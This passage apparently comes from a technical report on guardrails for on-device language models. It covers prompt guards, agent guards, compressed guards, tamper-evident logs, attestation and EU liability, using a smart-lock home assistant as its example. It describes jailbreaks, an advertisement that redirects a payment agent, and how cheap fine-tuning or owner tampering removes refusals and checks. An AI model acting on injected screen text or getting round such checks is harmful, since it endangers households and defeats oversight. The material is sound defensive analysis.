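The added protection causes more false alarms. In a separate test, the system blocked 88.0% of harmful prompts and 10.5% of harmless ones, compared with 69.0% and 1.5% for the model alone. If one household request in 1,000 is harmful, the system would raise about 119 false alarms for every harmful request it blocks. An owner who gets two false alarms a day may well turn the checks off.

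SAFESHIELD also handles each request separately, so it would not connect a remark that the neighbour is away with a later request to unlock her side door.

### Guards small enough for the device

In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) built a guard for quantized models on phones, a classifier with 15 million parameters that reads each prompt and either passes it to the model or blocks it. Because the guard works independently of the model, it can also help when an attacker has built a model to misbehave after quantization.

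The guard flagged about 94% of prompts in two sets that contained only harmful prompts, including jailbreaks. These sets cannot measure how often it flags harmless prompts, but on the researchers' own mixed data, that false-alarm rate was at most 2.9%. The attack they describe ends with a phone's owner seeking harmful information, and the owner could use an app without the guard.

*GUARD-SLM*, by Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), screens prompts without a separate guard model. A small classifier labels the local model's activations at the last token of the prompt as harmless or malicious before the model writes anything. With Llama 2 7B, eight of nine kinds of jailbreak never succeeded, and the ninth succeeded 0.74% of the time. The researchers' training prompts included the same nine kinds, so the result is weaker evidence of protection against new ones. Plain harmful requests were harder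 to spot. The classifier was right on only 53% of them when it used the first layer's activations, but on 99.5% when it used activations from the middle layers onward. For another model, Vicuna 7B, it never got above 93.5%.

A home assistant acts as well as talks, so *MobileGrail* is a closer match. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) designed this guard for agents that operate phone apps. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to a number in a message, and an advertisement leads the agent to choose another recipient. The guard may block any step from that choice onward and must block the tap that confirms the payment. By then the original message is no longer on the screen, so the guard keeps a short record of what the user authorised, which instructions came only from the screen and what the agent has already done.

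The researchers tested this record on 35 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair involved the same tap, but the user had authorised it in only one. A guard with the full record classified both cases correctly in 22 pairs, compared with 7 for a guard without the authorisation notes. Unlocking a door poses the same problem, because the command looks identical whoever asked for it.

A 16-bit version of MobileGrail with an extra round of reinforcement learning performed best, stopping 76.2% of violations. The fastest 4-bit version on a phone chip stopped 71.4%. In a live test of 110 tasks, the stronger version cut fully successful attacks from 13 to 3, although partly successful ones rose from 12 to 18. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because a blocked agent gets an explanation and can continue with the user's task.

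| Guard | Size | Delay | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | 15 million parameters | About 0.135 seconds per prompt on phones | About 94% of harmful prompts | At most 2.9% of harmless prompts |
| GUARD-SLM | A small classifier attached to the local model | 0.43 seconds on server graphics cards | Over 99% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B | Not reported |
| MobileGrail, 4 bits | 2 billion parameters, 3.67 GiB of memory | 4.7 seconds per action on a phone chip | 71.4% of violations | 14.3% of harmless tasks |

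These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the guards. Few people would notice LiteLMGuard's delay, but MobileGrail's would add about 38 seconds to an eight-step task. A home assistant could therefore run a tiny guard on every request and use a slower one only for requests involving locks or payments.

### Testing a compressed guard

A guard model for a phone usually needs compressing too. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) compressed Llama 3.2 1B, which takes up about 2.8 GB on a device, into a 440 MB guard. They removed 4 of the model's 16 layers, narrowed the others and trained it with 4-bit weights, using a larger guard as the teacher. They also cut its output layer from about 128,000 tokens to the 20 it needs to give a verdict. On a phone, the guard starts its verdict within 2.5 seconds.

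The table compares it with Llama Guard 3-1B, a full-size guard built from the same model. F1 combines the share of harmful material a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Language | F1, full-size | F1, compressed | False alarms, full-size | False alarms, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
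| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |

The compressed guard matched or beat the full-size guard's F1 score in four of eight languages other than English, according to Fedorov and colleagues' figures, although they say five. Its false-alarm rate did not fall in any of the eight. A developer who tested only in English would have seen both measures improve.

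Other guards lost less performance. *SafeVision* (2025), which checks images, reports slightly worse performance with a 4-bit cache. Reducing MobileGrail's short-reasoning version from 16 to 4 bits lowered the share of violations it stopped by 1.4 percentage points and its false alarm rate from 18.1% to 14.3%.

A compressed guard therefore needs the same kind of testing as a compressed model, in every language its users speak. Each test takes less work, because a program can grade the guard's short verdict. For GUARD-SLM, the developer may also have to train a new classifier for each variant, because the original was trained on 16-bit activations and quantizing the model changes them.

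Separate tests of the model and the guard can also be misleading. Suppose the model complies with 20% of harmful requests and the guard misses 12%. If the errors are independent, 2.4% of harmful requests get through. If the guard misses only requests that the model also complies with, 12% get through. The developer has to test the two together to find the actual rate.

### How Apple guards and updates its model

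Apple supplies both its on-device model and the guardrails around it as part of the operating system. In a 2025 forum thread, *FoundationModels GenerationError error 2 on iOS 26 beta 3*, an Apple engineer explained that the error means the system has flagged a prompt as possibly sensitive or unsafe. Apple staff also wrote, in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, that developers can sometimes turn the guardrails off, but that the model may still refuse. Apple's safeguards therefore include both the model's trained behavior and checks outside the model.

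Apple's on-device model changes when a person updates the operating system, so two people can use the same app with different models. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists new versions for iOS 26.4 in February 2026 and iOS 27 in June, and tells developers to test their prompts on each. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* recommends comparing the old and new models' outputs.

Updates can also remove a developer's own training. Apple used to let developers add adapters to its model but required a new one for each model version. According to a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, support for adapters ends with version 27 of the operating systems. Apps that relied on an adapter for their behavior have to produce it another way.

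Some of the failures that developers report on Apple's forums are false alarms. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer on iOS 27 reports that the guardrails blocked a harmless sporting name when the app asked for an answer in a fixed data format. The developer could find a more permissive setting only for plain text. A home assistant could have the same problem, since its commands also need a fixed format. These reports do not show that false alarms are the main problem, because a harmful answer that gets through may go unreported, while a wrongly blocked request breaks the app and leads its developer to post on the forum.

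In February, Apple also revised the guardrails to block harmless content less often. Apple did not state in its change log how much they improved or whether they now miss more harmful content, so an app's developer has to measure both.

Google takes a similar approach on Android, where a system service called AICore downloads and updates Gemini Nano for the apps that use it. App developers there also depend on a model that another company can replace.

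### Can anyone oversee a local model?

A critic of local deployment might argue that nobody can oversee these models:

1. No central log records what a local model does, so its developer cannot see it fail.
2. Owners can put off updates, so faulty versions stay in use.
3. Owners hold the weights, so they can alter the model or remove the checks around it.

**Records and reports.** The device can keep its own log. SAFESHIELD records each decision with the rule, the evidence and the outcome. If a stranger asks the hub to unlock the door, the record might show that the unlock rule requires a recognised voice, that the hub did not recognise this one and that it blocked the command. If each of 20 daily requests produced four 500-byte records, the log would grow by about 15 MB a year.

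To reveal tampering, each record can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before:

*h*ₙ = H(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where H is a function that gives a completely different result if its input changes at all. Editing one record then breaks every later link. Someone who controls the hub could still recalculate the whole chain, so the hub has to deposit the latest fingerprint elsewhere from time to time. The fingerprint reveals nothing readable about the household.

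The log itself is more sensitive because, as in the sample records that Zhou and colleagues print, it can include the full text of each request. In a home, such a log would show who came and went, and a controlling partner could use it to monitor everyone else. Storing only the rule and the outcome, and deleting old records, would reduce this risk but make failures harder to investigate.

Developers can also learn about failures across many homes without reading any log. Suppose each hub reports whether its guard blocked an unlock command that week. It first tosses a virtual coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it answers yes or no at random. If *p* is the true share of homes with a block and *y* the share of yes answers, then

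*y* = *p*/2 + 1/4, so *p* = 2*y* − 1/2.

A single yes reveals little, because a hub with nothing to report also sends a yes a quarter of the time. This noise makes the estimate less precise. If 1% of hubs have something to report, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points with 10,000 hubs and 0.17 with a million, so the method suits large vendors better than small ones. Repeated reports from the same home gradually weaken the privacy protection. The method also cannot count attacks that the guard did not detect.

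Voluntary reports provide more detail. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, Apple's staff ask developers to send in prompts that wrongly trigger the guardrails. These reports give Apple the actual text, but only from people who choose to share it.

A developer can put the weights, the guard and a version number in one package and sign it with a secret key. The hub checks the signature and refuses altered packages. It can also refuse older versions, which stops an attacker from reinstalling one with a known fault.

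Signing an update does not make owners install it, and they have good reasons to hesitate, since a new model can behave worse than the old one. If a home hub still runs a withdrawn version, a smart lock could reject voice commands from it while the lights and heating keep working. This would give the developer some power over the owner's front door, so the owner should always have a key or code that works without the hub.

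**Attestation** lets a lock or an online service check that the hub is running an approved version of its software and model. It requires a secure chip, which some devices have, with a key that the owner cannot easily extract. The lock or service sends the hub a random number, and the chip signs that number together with a fingerprint of the software and model the hub has loaded. The random number prevents the hub from reusing an old reply.

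*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses similar hardware for safety tests, so that others can verify that a result is genuine. A device could then prove that it runs the exact model that passed. But a genuine result can still come from a test that misses differences between models. In one of the paper's tests, the 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit versions of a model gave 11, 12 and 10 toxic answers respectively to 500 prompts, although the 2-bit version was clearly worse at following the required answer format.

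If a device has no secure chip, a checker could look for signs of tampering in the model's activations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measures how clearly a model separates harmful from harmless content. In cross-validation on 14 models, the method was right 71% of the time, which is too unreliable for deciding whether to block a hub. Storing a model at 4 bits changed its measurements by at most 4.4%. This stability helps the method recognise a compressed copy, but may also cause it to miss refusals lost through rounding.

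Attestation limits what owners can do with their own devices. A lock that accepts only approved hubs would also reject a hub whose owner had installed a more private model or repaired old software. A fair compromise would be to require attestation only for remote unlocking and other actions that could endanger people.

None of these measures stops someone from downloading open weights and running them on an ordinary computer without any checks, so the critic is right about that case. On a phone or hub whose maker controls the operating system and the lock, a good deal of oversight is possible without a central log of conversations. Most owners also want their doors to stay locked to strangers, so they have little reason to fight these protections. Protection is harder when an owner uses the assistant against a guest or a partner, because the owner controls the log, the updates and the settings.

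### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

A small company might compress an open model and sell it inside a home hub. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI systems that use them.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original. Even then, the company's duties as a provider cover only its modification.

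Compression alone uses far less compute than that threshold. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 8 × 10²². Calibrating a quantizer by running 128 samples of 2,048 tokens through the model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly 40 million times fewer than the threshold. However, a company that distills a model by training a large enough student from scratch is the provider of a new model.

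The compute threshold is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. Fine-tuning on 100 examples can remove most of a model's refusals at almost no cost, while using far less compute than the threshold. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, which leaves some room to consider changes that use little compute but have serious effects.

The company still has duties for the hub as a whole. If it sells the hub under its own name, it is the provider of that AI system, whoever made the model inside. The Act also transfers the provider's duties for a high-risk system to anyone who substantially modifies it. A home assistant with a door lock is probably not high-risk, although it could be if it served as a safety component in certain regulated products.

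The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets rules on compensation for injuries caused by defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defects caused by updates under their control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. Whether a change is substantial depends partly on whether it creates or increases a risk. A seller that compresses a model could therefore be liable for the resulting harm if the compressed model unlocks doors for strangers, even if the compression used too little computing power to make the seller the model's provider under the AI Act.
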